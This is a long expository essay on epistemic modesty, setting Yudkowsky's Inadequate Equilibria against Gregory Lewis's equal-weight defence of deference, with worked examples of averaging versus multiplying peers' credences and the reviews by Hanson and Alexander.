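# Epistemic modesty and the replies to Yudkowsky's Inadequate Equilibria

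## Yudkowsky's case against deferring to experts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on decision theory and artificial intelligence at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the short book *Inadequate Equilibria* online, chapter by chapter, in autumn 2017. The book is about when a person may expect to do better than the professionals and institutions responsible for getting a question right. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes it as a meditation on when, if ever, it is rational to act as if one knew better than the leading experts. Yudkowsky's answer is inadequacy analysis, a method of predicting from people's incentives where a society will leave useful things undone. He rejects a competing answer, which he calls modesty.

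A credence is the probability a person gives to a proposition. Practising epistemic modesty means setting your credences according to who believes what and how reliable those people are. An epistemic peer is someone as likely as you to be right on the question, and an epistemic superior is someone more likely. The object level is the evidence about the question itself, as opposed to facts about the people judging it. You take the inside view when you weigh that evidence yourself, and the outside view when you ask how often people in your position are right.

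Psychologists have shown that the outside view can be more accurate than the inside view. In a 2002 experiment that Yudkowsky cites, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked one group of people to describe their Christmas shopping plans in detail. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, who only gave a date, expected on average to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

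Advocates of modesty apply the same lesson to beliefs in general. The software developer Hal Finney proposed adopting the majority view on most questions unless he had very good reasons not to. Others appeal to the Dunning-Kruger experiments, in which people who scored in the bottom half on a test thought they had beaten about 60% of the others, and people in the top half about 70%. If the skilled and the unskilled rate themselves so similarly, feeling skilled is weak evidence of skill, so a modest person starts by assuming a 50% chance of being below average.

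### Inadequacy analysis

Yudkowsky begins with an old joke about two economists. One sees a $20 bill on the street, and the other says it can't be real, because someone would already have picked it up. On a quiet street the second economist is wrong, since people do drop money and somebody has to find it first. But a bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down, because thousands of people with a reason to pick it up have walked past it.

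Large stock markets resemble the station. Anyone who spots a mispriced share can profit by trading on it, and the trade pushes the price towards its proper value, so an amateur cannot predict the average change in the price. Economists call such a market efficient. Housing markets are different because nobody can short-sell a house (borrow it, sell it, and buy it back after the price falls). Yudkowsky imagines a boom town where 20,000 overoptimistic buyers compete for 10,000 houses. They bid until half of them give up, and fund managers who foresee a crash cannot bring the price down. He calls this market inexploitable because an outsider who sees that the price is wrong cannot profit from it. He similarly sees the Bank of Japan's monetary policy as an error that outsiders could recognise but only the Bank could correct.

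Adequacy is the broader idea, and it is always relative to a rate of exchange. Medicine is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if someone has already taken every obvious opportunity to save lives at that rate.

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three kinds, which he illustrates mainly with a harmful formula for feeding infants intravenously.

- **Decision-makers who do not gain from doing right.** A scientist who repeats a small study on a proper scale does the public a service, but prestigious journals prefer discoveries, and the credit goes to whoever suggested the result first.
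- **Knowledge that cannot reach the people who need it.** An honest seller knows that a used car is sound and worth $10,000. The buyer cannot tell it from a bad one and offers $8,000. Some honest sellers then leave the market, the share of bad cars rises, and buyers offer less still.
- **Bad equilibria that nobody can leave alone.** In a Nash equilibrium each person is already making their best move given what everyone else does. If someone built a better version of the classified-ads site Craigslist, all its users might gain by moving together, but the first seller to move would find no buyers there.

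Yudkowsky's model of academic research shows how two such faults can keep each other in place. In the model, a project happens only if one academic and one grantmaker both want it. Academics want citations, and some academic will take any visible chance to earn two citations per day of work. If 40 days of work would bring 80 citations, for example, somebody will do it. Most papers earn far fewer citations per day than this threshold.

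Suppose first that the grantmakers are altruists who will fund anything that buys a quality-adjusted life-year (QALY, roughly one year of life in good health) for $100. A project worth 1,000 QALYs per dollar can still go undone because it brings researchers too few citations. But a single researcher who cares more about lives than citations will take it up, and the grantmakers will fund it. A second such researcher will take the next most neglected project, at perhaps 500 QALYs per dollar, and each additional one will improve the field further.

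Now suppose that the grantmakers want prestige. At least one of them will always pay $50,000 for an association with Stephen Hawking, which Yudkowsky converts into a price of 20 "microHawkings" per dollar. To go ahead, a project now needs two citations per workday and 20 microHawkings per dollar. A project could offer 100 QALYs per dollar, ten thousand times what the altruists had demanded, and still go undone because it brings little prestige and few citations. An altruistic researcher would find no grantmaker to fund it, and an altruistic grantmaker would find no qualified researcher to do it. The work would begin only if both came along and found each other.

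The numbers are invented, and Yudkowsky admits that the argument has gaps, since academia matches researchers with funders much less smoothly than a stock exchange matches buyers with sellers. The model does show that a hugely valuable project can go unfunded while everyone involved competes hard and responds sensibly to incentives. It does not show that any particular neglected idea is such a project. Yudkowsky warns that a careless person can produce an inadequacy argument against almost any institution.

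### What readers may hope to achieve

The practical claims in *Inadequate Equilibria* are fairly restrained, though Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2017), calls the book, among other things, a defence of Yudkowsky's own arrogance. Yudkowsky states these claims as three rates of success in the fourth chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*.

Yudkowsky says that a person may substantially improve on their civilisation's knowledge zero to two times in a lifetime, after years of effort. He thinks a few people will make six to ten such advances, but that anyone who counts more than ten is a crackpot. He includes his own work on decision theory among these advances, and adds that others quickly improved on it.

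Yudkowsky argues that about once a year, after a few weeks of research and a lot of testing, a person may combine existing unorthodox ideas to solve a problem of their own better than the best standard solution does. One example is the bright lamps he hung up to treat his wife's winter depression. Another is a meal-replacement drink he designed, which seemed better to him than the commercial recipes but did not control his weight in the long run.

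The third kind of success, which is much more frequent, is picking a side in an existing dispute among experts when one can follow the arguments reasonably well and there are strong signs of who is reliable. On Japan, Yudkowsky sided with the economist Scott Sumner rather than inventing a monetary policy himself. He compares the task to guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race, which is far easier than winning it.

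Most of the book's practical value depends on this last claim, and it is the one most open to a modest person's doubts. Picking the right dissenter still requires judging experts better than the mainstream does, and Yudkowsky grants that many people who try it end up trusting faith healers. His remedy is to check each case. He reports misjudging doctors in both directions. He once feared brain damage when his then girlfriend was having her first migraine, and he put up with dandruff for eight years after a dermatologist's treatment failed, until he found an antifungal shampoo that worked by reading online.

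### The attack on modesty

Crackpots also think they are good at telling sound experts from unsound ones. Someone who pressed this point on Yudkowsky asked, "But then what do you say to the Republican?" Another acquaintance suggested thinking of every brain as a black box that emits opinions. On this view, each of us received our box at random, so none of us may start by assuming that ours is better than average.

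Yudkowsky says he did not start by assuming that he reasons well. He learned methods of reasoning, practised them, and watched how he and other people performed. Probability theory requires reasoners to condition on all the available evidence, including evidence about themselves. Someone who knows Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a credence on new evidence, should therefore estimate P(accurate | knows Bayes's rule), the probability of being accurate given that knowledge, rather than P(accurate). He argues that modest people reduce everything they know about their own methods to "I use an epistemology which I think is good", and then ask how well people who fit that description do on average. A crackpot could use the same argument to justify trusting their own reasoning, but Yudkowsky thinks no verbal rule of reasoning can prevent misuse, just as no programming language can stop people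 from writing bad code.

The principle is sound, but it does not determine how much the extra evidence is worth. Knowing Bayes's rule might make a person much more accurate about monetary policy or hardly more accurate at all, and Yudkowsky offers mostly his own experience as evidence on this question.

He then turns to the best theoretical support for modesty, a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It shows that two ideal Bayesian reasoners who started from the same priors must have equal current credences in a proposition if those credences are common knowledge (each knows both, each knows that the other knows, and so on). Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended the result to weaker assumptions. When two people with the same priors understand each other fully and still disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake.

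Finney gives an example of how the agreement comes about. Two coins have both landed heads. You see only the first, another person sees only the second, and each of you gives a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. When you hear the other person's 1/2, you can infer that their coin is heads, because they would have said zero if it were tails. They infer the same about yours, and you both move to 1. Compromising by averaging your reports would have left you both at 1/2. Yudkowsky's point about the theorem is that ideal reasoners agree as a by-product of each seeking the truth, so it does not follow that imperfect reasoners get closer to the truth by pushing themselves to agree.

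Yudkowsky does sometimes defer, and he describes how he began to do so. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, wanted to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they can no longer recover. He wanted to write a careful script for local discussion groups, while Salamon wanted to find volunteers, improvise a session and see what happened. He heard her reasons, decided he was more likely to be right than she was, and spent a couple of months working on the script with her. The script failed badly when an experienced group leader tried it.

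Yudkowsky concluded that when he and Salamon differed, he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, a skill he calls meta-rationality. He did not conclude that she was usually right. Conditions close to those of the agreement theorem held between them, and he became reluctant to go on disagreeing with her once she had heard him out. He adds that common forms of modesty would not have helped, because there was no majority to follow and his record in teaching rationality would have looked more impressive to an outsider. This is a fair point against deferring to reputation, but a weaker one against deferring to peers. The difficulty was in recognising Salamon as a peer, and anyone who had already done so would have given her view equal weight before the two months began.

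Yudkowsky next tries to show that modesty leads to absurdity. He asked the man with the black boxes why he did not believe in God when most people do. "Just no," the man replied. But the black-box view requires him to average his credence in God with everyone else's, which would give about 80%. If he may refuse, he is at some level trusting his own reasoning over the majority's, which modesty was supposed to rule out. Counting only the members of the National Academy of Sciences, who mostly do not believe, does not help, because a theist can claim the same right to count only priests.

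For the last step, Yudkowsky wrote his own version of the modest principle, Rule M, because he had found no modest person who had formalised it. How well it fits any real position is therefore open to dispute. The rule concerns a broad class of beliefs X, such as "my way of forming beliefs is better than average". Some people with such beliefs trust the Bible (X1), some the words of Muhammad (X2), and some Bayes's rule (X3). If the class has an average fallibility F, and most people in it think they are an exception, Rule M requires each of them to put their own fallibility at F, and a person in X3 may not ask how fallible the people in X3 are.

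Yudkowsky applies Rule M to sleep. People who don't think they are dreaming are either awake or asleep without realising it, and about a third of the moments spent in this state belong to sleepers. Under Rule M, you must therefore assign a probability of around 33% to being asleep right now. You can't lower that figure by pointing out that waking life feels quite unlike a dream, because a dreamer could claim that too. Even if you count only two hours of dreaming a night against sixteen hours awake, the rule still gives about 11%. By the same reasoning, the first superintelligent machine would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, because every earlier agent who believed itself superintelligent was deluded. Yudkowsky thinks that people who are awake have evidence of being awake and may use it, even if a dreamer would misuse the same reasoning.

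Yudkowsky says his deepest objection is simpler. He has seen neither a sensible formal theory behind modesty nor modest people who outperform everyone else, and if he saw both he would take the view very seriously. The demand is reasonable, and it applies equally to people who trust themselves. He turns to motives only after making these arguments. He suspects that modesty appeals to people who dread failing in public and to people who resent anyone who claims unearned status, though he accepts that a view held from suspect motives can still be true.

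### The order of publication

The fullest defence of modesty, Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), appeared before these attacks on it. Lewis posted it on 29 October on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who look for the most effective ways to do good. Yudkowsky's chapter on the three kinds of success followed on 9 November, his chapter against overusing the outside view on 12 November, and the chapter with Rule M, the dreamer and the Salamon episode on 14 November. Alexander reviewed the book on 30 November. Lewis's essay discusses the general idea that bad incentives lead whole professions astray, but it does not reply point by point to Yudkowsky's chapters, which Lewis could not yet have read.

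Yudkowsky and Lewis also mean somewhat different things by "modesty". On LessWrong, where both texts appeared, one reader who had encouraged Lewis to post there worried that people would take Yudkowsky's "modest epistemology" to mean only Lewis's version. Yudkowsky uses the term for a range of positions and habits, from Finney's deference to the majority to the startup founder who will not plan for his company to outgrow the average firm in a related industry. Lewis defends strong modesty, on which your own conviction should weigh no more than that of one other epistemic peer. He would have people defer to their peers and superiors, not to mankind at large, so the objection from theism does not commit him to an 80% credence in God, though it is very awkward for Finney.

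## Lewis's argument that your own view deserves no extra weight

Lewis argues that in virtually all cases the opinions of your epistemic peers and superiors should dominate your credence. Your own conviction counts as one peer's opinion, so if nine peers have also considered a question, your reading of the evidence gets a tenth of the weight. Lewis defends this as a policy for real life as well as a theory. His rough rule is to find the experts best placed to answer a question and believe whatever they agree on. If they disagree, you should have little confidence in any answer, however convincing one side looks to you.

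Some modesty is hard to reject. If you think the bins go out on Thursday, but on Tuesday morning you see that all your neighbours have put theirs out, you should at least have doubts. Lewis has to prove the much stronger claim that your own view deserves no extra weight.

### The case for equal weight

Lewis starts with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at judging whether a tree is an oak. They argue about one tree until each knows all of the other's reasons. Adam still has a credence of 0.8 that it is an oak, and Beatrice has 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows that the two are peers. Lewis thinks Oliver should settle on 0.6, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are peers, so they should do the same. Adam may not understand why the shape of the leaves doesn't persuade Beatrice, but she is just as puzzled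 that it persuades him, and either could be mistaken.

Squared error gives a way to check this. The truth counts as 1 if the tree is an oak and 0 if it isn't, and a person's score is the square of the distance between their credence and the truth. Lower scores are better.

| | If it is an oak | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Adam (0.8) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Beatrice (0.4) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Average of their two scores | 0.20 | 0.40 |
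| A credence of 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The credence of 0.6 scores 0.04 better than the average of the two peers' scores, whether or not the tree is an oak. The gain is always the square of half the distance between the two credences, so it is positive whenever peers disagree.

This shows that splitting the difference is better than tossing a coin to decide whom to believe, but not that 0.6 is the best way to combine the two opinions. Any credence between about 0.56 and 0.63 also beats the coin toss in both cases. And if Adam said 0.8 and Beatrice 0.4 about thousands of trees, and 73% of those trees were oaks, the best credence would be 0.73.

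Lewis adds that Oliver could make money from the disagreement. He could buy a ticket from Beatrice for 45p that pays £1 if the tree is an oak, sell an identical ticket to Adam for 75p, and keep 30p whatever the tree is. But Adam and Beatrice could stop him by agreeing on any shared credence, so the bet is no reason to prefer 0.6 either.

Lewis argues that Adam's detailed reasons don't entitle his view to more weight than Beatrice's single number, because his credence of 0.8 already summarises those reasons. If Adam averages the two credences and then moves back towards 0.8 because of the leaves, he counts the leaves twice. This is a good objection to adjusting the average afterwards, but it leaves open whether two numbers contain enough information to find the right answer.

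Adam might instead decide that anyone so wrong about the tree can't be his peer. A commenter on the essay defended this reasoning when one has good arguments about the disputed question itself. Lewis rejects it because a crackpot who thinks there are no more real numbers than whole numbers could use it to conclude that all mathematicians are fools.

With more people, Lewis's argument becomes the familiar argument about crowds. When many people guess the number of sweets in a jar, their average is usually closer to the true number than almost any single guess. If the guesses scatter around the true number and their errors are independent, the average's typical error is one person's typical error divided by the square root of the number of guesses. Averaging ten guesses cuts the typical error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

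The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose they correlate at 0.25, which would happen if a quarter of the variance in each guess came from a source common to everyone. The average of a hundred guesses then has about half the error of one guess, so a hundred people are worth about four independent ones. Adding a million more would hardly help, because averaging never cancels the shared error. Lewis points out that an unknown bias is as likely to be Beatrice's as Adam's, so the possibility of bias gives neither a reason to favour themselves. He is right about biases that differ between peers. But Yudkowsky describes how bad incentives could lead an entire profession to share an error, and in that case agreement among many experts is much weaker evidence than it looks.

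Lewis wants people to defer even more to their epistemic superiors. He compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds practically no information about the time, so you should not average the two readings.

Human experts are rarely that much better. Suppose an expert's typical error is half of yours and your errors are independent. The most accurate combination gives your estimate a fifth of the weight, and its error is about 10% smaller than the expert's alone. If your errors correlate at 0.5, the best weight for your estimate is zero. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which complete deference is plainly right. Two people share all their information and agree on a credence, and then only one of them learns more. The other should adopt that person's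 new credence, which takes account of everything they both knew as well as the new information.

Lewis combines these ideas in a story about perfect reasoners who all hold the same correct credence. Overnight they lose some of their information and reasoning ability, each to a different degree, and they wake up disagreeing and unable to remember their original credence. If they are all about equally impaired, their best guess at that credence is somewhere in the middle. If the less impaired people tend to have higher credences, everyone should extend that trend, possibly to a credence higher than anyone now holds, which no average could produce.

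### Where averaging goes wrong

Lewis says that Adam and Beatrice should meet in the middle even if they can't discuss the tree and learn only each other's credences. He argues that neither knows whether the other has seen something new, and neither should assume that their own evidence is better. This is a reason to treat the two credences alike, but it does not show that they should settle on 0.6.

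Suppose both began at 0.5 and then each found separate evidence, Adam from the leaves and Beatrice from the bark. Adam's credence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 for an oak, so his evidence multiplied his even starting odds by 4. Beatrice's 0.4 means odds of 2 to 3, so hers multiplied them by 2/3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the tree is an oak and when it isn't, then by Bayes's rule they should multiply the even starting odds by both factors, which gives odds of 8 to 3, or a credence of 8/11, about 0.73. Averaging their credences doesn't account for Adam's evidence being stronger than Beatrice's.

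Easwaran and colleagues call this method Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If two people have credences p and q, the new credence is pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)). They propose it as a shortcut for people who can't carry out a full Bayesian calculation, which would require an opinion in advance about every credence another person might report.

Upco differs most clearly from averaging when people agree. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% sure of a drug dose and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at 96%. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less sure, although the colleague has just confirmed the dose. Upco raises the first doctor's credence above 0.998. If you average after each meeting, the result also depends on the order in which you meet people. If your credence is 0.3 and you meet a peer at 0.5 and then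 one at 0.8, you end at 0.6, while the opposite order gives 0.525. Upco gives about 0.63 either way.

Many philosophers use examples in which peers have exactly opposite credences, such as 0.8 and 0.2. Averaging and Upco both give 0.5 in these cases, which Easwaran and colleagues think has misled people into treating equal weight and averaging as the same thing. Upco also gives the two opinions equal weight, since the result would be the same if the two people swapped credences. Given the numbers, Lewis was wrong to advise meeting in the middle, but his central claim that your own view deserves no extra weight still stands.

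Upco can go wrong too, because the right answer depends on the credences people started with. Easwaran and colleagues adjust the rule for peers who share background knowledge. If Adam and Beatrice both knew that 40% of the trees in the wood were oaks, Beatrice's 0.4 would show that she had learned nothing either way, and both should move to 0.8. If 80% were oaks, Adam would be the one who had learned nothing, and both should move to 0.4. Averaging would be exactly right if the figure were 64%.

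The two-coin case from the debate over Aumann's theorem is harder still. Each person gives 1/2 for two heads when the right answer is 1, and both averaging and the simple version of Upco stay at 1/2. Adjusting for the starting probability of 1/4 raises the answer only to 3/4. The adjusted rule treats the two reports as independent when at least one coin is tails, but in that case it would be impossible for both people to report 1/2.

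Averaging does better when peers have the same evidence and differ only in how they read it, as Adam and Beatrice do after their long argument. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two meteorologists with the same data. Both are sure that the data support a probability of rain of either 0.6 or 0.4. One is 75% confident that it's 0.6 and the other is 75% confident that it's 0.4, so they arrive at 0.55 and 0.45. They should both move to 0.5. But if both had arrived at 0.55, each would have reason to be more confident in their reading, and they should rise to about 0.58.

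Lewis concedes in a footnote that straight averaging "doesn't quite work" for technical reasons, and mentions the two coins in another. He expects a more precise rule to give effectively the same results, but the doctors' chance of error is about 3.5% by averaging and under 0.2% by Upco. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) gives further support to multiplying. It argues that when people report opinions about objective chances without giving their evidence, Upco in effect adds their evidence to your own. It also argues that laypeople can sometimes use Upco to resolve disagreements between experts. Lewis's rough rule would leave laypeople with little confidence in any answer.

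### Does modesty defeat itself?

Lewis reports that only a minority of epistemologists, and of his more intelligent friends, accept views like his. Someone who defers to experts on most questions should apparently defer to them on this one too, and so be less modest.

Lewis offers two defences and calls both incomplete. One is that his opponents may mean only that people are entitled to hold firm after a disagreement, not that doing so makes them more accurate. People who care only about accuracy might oppose modesty less. But Lewis recognises that a modest person would also have to defer about whether accuracy is all that matters.

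His other defence is that many theories have trouble when applied to themselves. Someone who spreads their confidence over several moral theories has this trouble if they are also unsure how to handle moral uncertainty. Milder forms of modesty can lead to a similar loop. If most people hold firm when others disagree, a mildly modest person should become a bit less modest, and must then reconsider the disagreement by the new standard. A rule of ignoring other people's opinions avoids the problem, but following it would also mean ignoring the evidence of your neighbours' bins. Lewis therefore proposes being modest about everything except the norms of modesty, and admits that this is inelegant.

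The blog post *Epistemic modesty*, whose author arrived at the symmetry argument independently in 2017, describes a related regress. Suppose you form your beliefs by some system R. Since R may be flawed, you switch to R′, which is a little less confident about most things. But R′ may also be flawed, so you keep correcting until you believe hardly anything. If the corrections shrank fast enough, you could keep most of your confidence. The author doubts they would, because a peer who strongly disagrees can force a correction to 50%. Lewis's exemption would stop the regress, but only by ruling out any further doubt about the method.

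The exemption is hard to justify because nothing in the symmetry argument depends on what the disagreement is about. An epistemologist as capable as Lewis who rejects strong modesty seems to deserve the same weight as Beatrice. Someone who distrusts economists could claim the same exemption for economics, and Lewis would need a reason to refuse it. Still, the objection counts mainly against the strength of his view. A person who took the majority of epistemologists seriously would probably give their own opinion somewhat more than equal weight, without ignoring everyone else's.

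### If everyone defers

A community of modest people can also mislead itself. Suppose Adam's own credence is 0.8, and Beatrice and a third peer, Charlie, each have 0.4. By Lewis's method they should all settle on the average, about 0.53. But suppose Beatrice has already averaged her view with Adam's and reports 0.6. When Charlie averages 0.8, 0.6 and his own 0.4, he gets 0.6, because he has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. In a large group, this can create a consensus that few people's own evidence supports.

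Multiplying does not remove the problem. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, one person has a credence of 0.8 and two others each have 0.6, which should combine to 0.9. If the two others have already updated on each other and the first person treats their new opinions as independent, the first person will reach about 0.95. Giving each new opinion half weight brings the result back to 0.9, but this requires knowing who has talked to whom.

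Lewis's solution is to keep two credences. Beatrice can say the tree is an oak with probability 0.4 by her lights (on her own reading of the evidence) and 0.6 all things considered. She should usually report the 0.4, so that others can combine it with their own views, and use the 0.6 for her decisions.

Lewis gives the same answer to the charge that modest people are free riders. If everyone only deferred, nobody would find new evidence or discover that the experts were wrong. A researcher with two credences can develop and defend an unpopular theory while believing it is probably false. This can benefit the group. If twenty people each pursue a different idea with an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed.

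Lewis's example is Scott Sumner, the economist whose side Yudkowsky took on Japan. Sumner describes himself as a "worker ant" who nudges economics towards the truth by reaching conclusions independently of the consensus. But he says that if he were dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy, since he sees no objective reason to favour his own view over that of another economist, Paul Krugman. By this standard, Yudkowsky trusted Sumner's theory as a guide to policy more than Sumner himself would have.

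Juries work in a similar way. In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust imagines 99 jurors who each judge the evidence by their own standards and vote without discussing the case. If each has a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. The jurors should trust the majority more than themselves, but the majority is reliable only because they keep using their own weaker standards. Daoust concludes that people may reasonably keep standards they know are not the best available.

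A later commenter on Lewis's essay used simulations to study the effect of people reporting opinions they have already adjusted toward the crowd's. In the simulations, people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each announces a mixture of their own observation and the crowd's average so far, with the average making up a share D. The larger D is, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight, although it gets there eventually unless D is 100%. Individual guesses were most accurate when D was about 78%. When the rest of the group deferred less than this, a person did best by simply copying the average. The commenter compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by a choice that leaves the group worse off.

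The commenter's formula shows how large the loss can be. If D is 78% and the first guesser has nobody to defer to, the first guess still makes up about 39% of the average after a hundred people have spoken. The average is then off by about 0.4 times the typical error of a single observation, compared with 0.1 times if everyone had announced their own observation.

In this model, keeping Lewis's two credences lets each person be accurate without slowing the group's learning. Everyone announces what they observed, so the group learns as fast as it can, and each person privately believes the average.

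Listeners must know which credence a speaker is reporting. Another commenter thought that most intelligent people she knew had never explicitly distinguished the two. Actions can also reveal the private credence, but if donors follow the consensus when they give, an observer may mistake their donations for independent support and count the same opinions again.

The model also assumes that everyone in the crowd can look at the cow without effort. Real evidence can take years to collect, and a modest person who collects it may end up with almost the same all-things-considered credence as someone who waited for the experts to report. People who keep two credences know what to report after they investigate, but they have little reason to investigate. Lewis accepts that many people may be unable to devote their lives to an idea they expect to fail, and that the best researchers may need to be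 overconfident. He suggests a division of labour in which eccentric, overconfident people search for new ideas and more cautious people judge them, which means some of the community's most useful members would not be modest.

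## Hanson and Alexander on knowing that you are an exception

Yudkowsky and Lewis both accept that some people reason better than others. To act on this, you have to know whether you are one of the better reasoners, and people who reason badly can feel just as sure that they reason well. Robin Hanson and Scott Alexander both recommended *Inadequate Equilibria* in their reviews but thought it dealt poorly with this problem.

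Hanson is an economist who used to share a blog with Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky accepts Hanson's work with Tyler Cowen on why rational people should not knowingly disagree. Hanson's review, *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017), treats *Inadequate Equilibria* as two disconnected books. He thinks the larger one explains very well how individuals can improve on official advice, but the smaller one largely fails to explain how a reader could expect to pick the right side when experts disagree.

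### What broken institutions explain

Hanson agrees that people can sometimes solve their own problems better than the official experts. For example, when officials choose which exit to signpost, they often try to please residents who want less traffic, so a driver with a map can find a better route. Investment advisers recommend active trading too often, and many of their clients would do better in index funds, which hold a broad slice of the market. Hanson thinks official advisers also recommend too much medicine, schooling and religion, perhaps because they try harder to impress and help each other than to help their clients.

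But reasonable people could all agree that an individual who acts directly will often do better than an expert who has to work through a broken institution. So bad incentives can't by themselves explain why people disagree, and they don't show that a reader can tell which of two experts who disagree is right.

Hanson's examples also differ in how easily a layperson can check them. Anyone can compare a road sign with a map, or a fund's returns with the market's. To know that doctors treat too much, you first have to side with Hanson against many medical experts. The blog post *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* mentions his stronger claim that medicine doesn't improve health, along with other writers' claims about dieting, sleep and education. Very smart people defend such claims at length and others criticise them, often leaving the reader unsure what to think.

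Picking a side in a dispute like this requires more meta-rationality than the disputing experts have, not just more than the general public has. As evidence of his own meta-rationality, Yudkowsky says that he knows Bayes's rule, has learned to avoid the sunk cost fallacy and has practised techniques against bias. Hanson grants that such clues might be real, and that people who reason badly might fail to use them. But he complains that Yudkowsky offers no data showing that the clues work, or that they work well enough to justify the disagreements Yudkowsky defends. Relevant experience might be a better clue, which Yudkowsky often lacks.

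A rough calculation shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose one person in ten can reliably pick the right side in expert disputes, and that 90% of these good judges have studied Bayes's rule and the common biases, compared with 30% of everyone else. If you have studied them too, your chance of being a good judge rises from 10% to 25%. For it to reach 50%, the training would have to be nine times as common among good judges as among everyone else. If the experts have studied the same things, your training gives you no advantage over them.

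In an essay that accompanied the book, Yudkowsky responds to the charge of overconfidence by pointing out that around 10% of undergraduates escape any given bias in laboratory tests. He thinks that with practice he should be able to match the least overconfident tenth. That seems achievable, but it doesn't answer Hanson's objection, because it compares him with undergraduates rather than with the economists who argued about Japan. The students who escape one bias also may not be the ones who escape the next.

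Hanson would prefer to settle many disagreements with betting markets, including disagreements about whose judgement to trust. Bettors would tend to make or lose money depending on whether their insight was real, so nobody would have to rely on their own opinion of themselves. He regrets that Yudkowsky seems more interested in betting as a personal virtue than as a way to repair institutions.

### Caring more about the truth

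Hanson guesses at how Yudkowsky would connect the two halves of the book. Perhaps experts tend to deny that their incentives are bad, and other people don't like to contradict anyone of high status. Someone willing to be cynical about institutions would then be right more often than average. Hanson thinks this argument can justify some disagreement, but only in siding with low-status critics against high-status experts, and Yudkowsky often seems to do the opposite.

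He also notices that Yudkowsky expects to outperform the world in some areas where he cannot act directly. Yudkowsky says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to found, can do better than academia because it is funded by individual donations and deliberately avoids academia's incentives. He also finds it conceivable that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a small organisation that teaches reasoning skills, could noticeably speed up the world's innovation. To do so, it would need twenty times its budget, four years of experiments, and a group of promising biotechnology students to train for a year. Both organisations, like the experts, have to work through other people. Independence from journals may well help MIRI, but donors also struggle to tell good research from bad, which is one of Yudkowsky's three causes of inadequacy.

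Hanson concludes that Yudkowsky probably sees himself and his associates as only moderately smarter than others, but as caring much more about the truth, enough to contradict important people and sacrifice their careers. Hanson points out that people on many sides of many disputes say the same about themselves. Most of them must be wrong. Some people surely do care more about the truth than others, but those who wrongly believe this about themselves would say the same thing.

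*Prefer Contrarian Questions*, another post on Hanson's blog, describes a way to reduce the harm from this mistake. It warns that most people who think they don't care about prestige are wrong, but says that if you study an unusual question, deceiving yourself about your motives will hardly affect your answer. Hanson's example is his own work on how society would change if people could run copies of human brains on computers. This approach doesn't protect someone who takes an unpopular side on a subject that experts have already studied.

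Hanson makes an exception for people attempting a major advance. If only an unusually good reasoner is likely to succeed, you improve your chances by assuming that you are one while you work. If the assumption is false, you would probably have failed anyway. The assumption is therefore useful for the work, but it isn't evidence that you are right. Hanson would ideally limit it to subjects close to the possible advance, though he suspects that people find this hard. One way to do this would be to use Lewis's distinction between credence by your own lights and credence all things considered.

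In *Best Case Contrarians*, Hanson extends this idea from beliefs to actions. Averaged over many topics, the median opinion is the most accurate, so people with extreme opinions tend to be less accurate. But groups also fall into conformity traps, where everyone does something harmful because everyone else does it. In Hanson's example, salmon swim up dangerous rivers to mate, and only a third of them survive the trip back. One salmon might propose staying in the sea. The others should be suspicious, since weak swimmers have the most reason to propose this, but the proposal could also come from a salmon that is unusually good at seeing the trap. If the gain from success is thirty times the loss from failure, even an attempt with a 5% chance of success is worth making. This kind of contrarian needs good judgement about when to leave the group, but need not be better than others at finding the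 truth in general.

### Where the outside view helps

Alexander tests the problem on cases where the right answer is fairly clear. His father used to get talked into attending sales presentations for time-shares (part-ownership of a holiday home), and left each one convinced he should buy. His family reminded him that everyone who bought one regretted it. He replied that this one had no hidden problems, because the salespeople had said so. In the end he accepted that he was probably a typical member of the audience and didn't buy, even though the offer still sounded excellent to him.

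Alexander had a similar experience with books about Atlantis and ancient astronauts, which convinced him when he was young. Nobody had bothered to refute most of them, but the few that had been refuted had seemed just as convincing, so he decided that the rest were probably wrong too.

Ordinary Bayesian reasoning explains both cases. If a sales talk persuades nine in ten listeners regardless of whether the deal is good, then feeling persuaded is no evidence about the deal. Alexander could also test his own judgement a little by comparing how convincing he had found the refuted books and the others. He and his father learned that their own conviction was very weak evidence, and they could give it little weight without ignoring any evidence.

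*The Three Christs of Ypsilanti* describes three men in a psychiatric hospital who each believed he was Jesus. Each could see that the other two were deluded, but none concluded that he probably was too. At most one could be right, so their average chance of being right was no more than a third, even before considering how unlikely the claim was. Alexander imagines them giving equally bad reasons for being the exception. One protests that the archangel Gabriel told him who he was, while another trusts his own vision of a dove and dismisses voices as a common symptom of schizophrenia.

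He sees the same mistake in politics. People readily agree that the media are biased and that tribal loyalty distorts most people's beliefs. When he suggests they should therefore be less sure of their own politics, they reply that their facts come from Vox, a news site that backs everything up with statistics.

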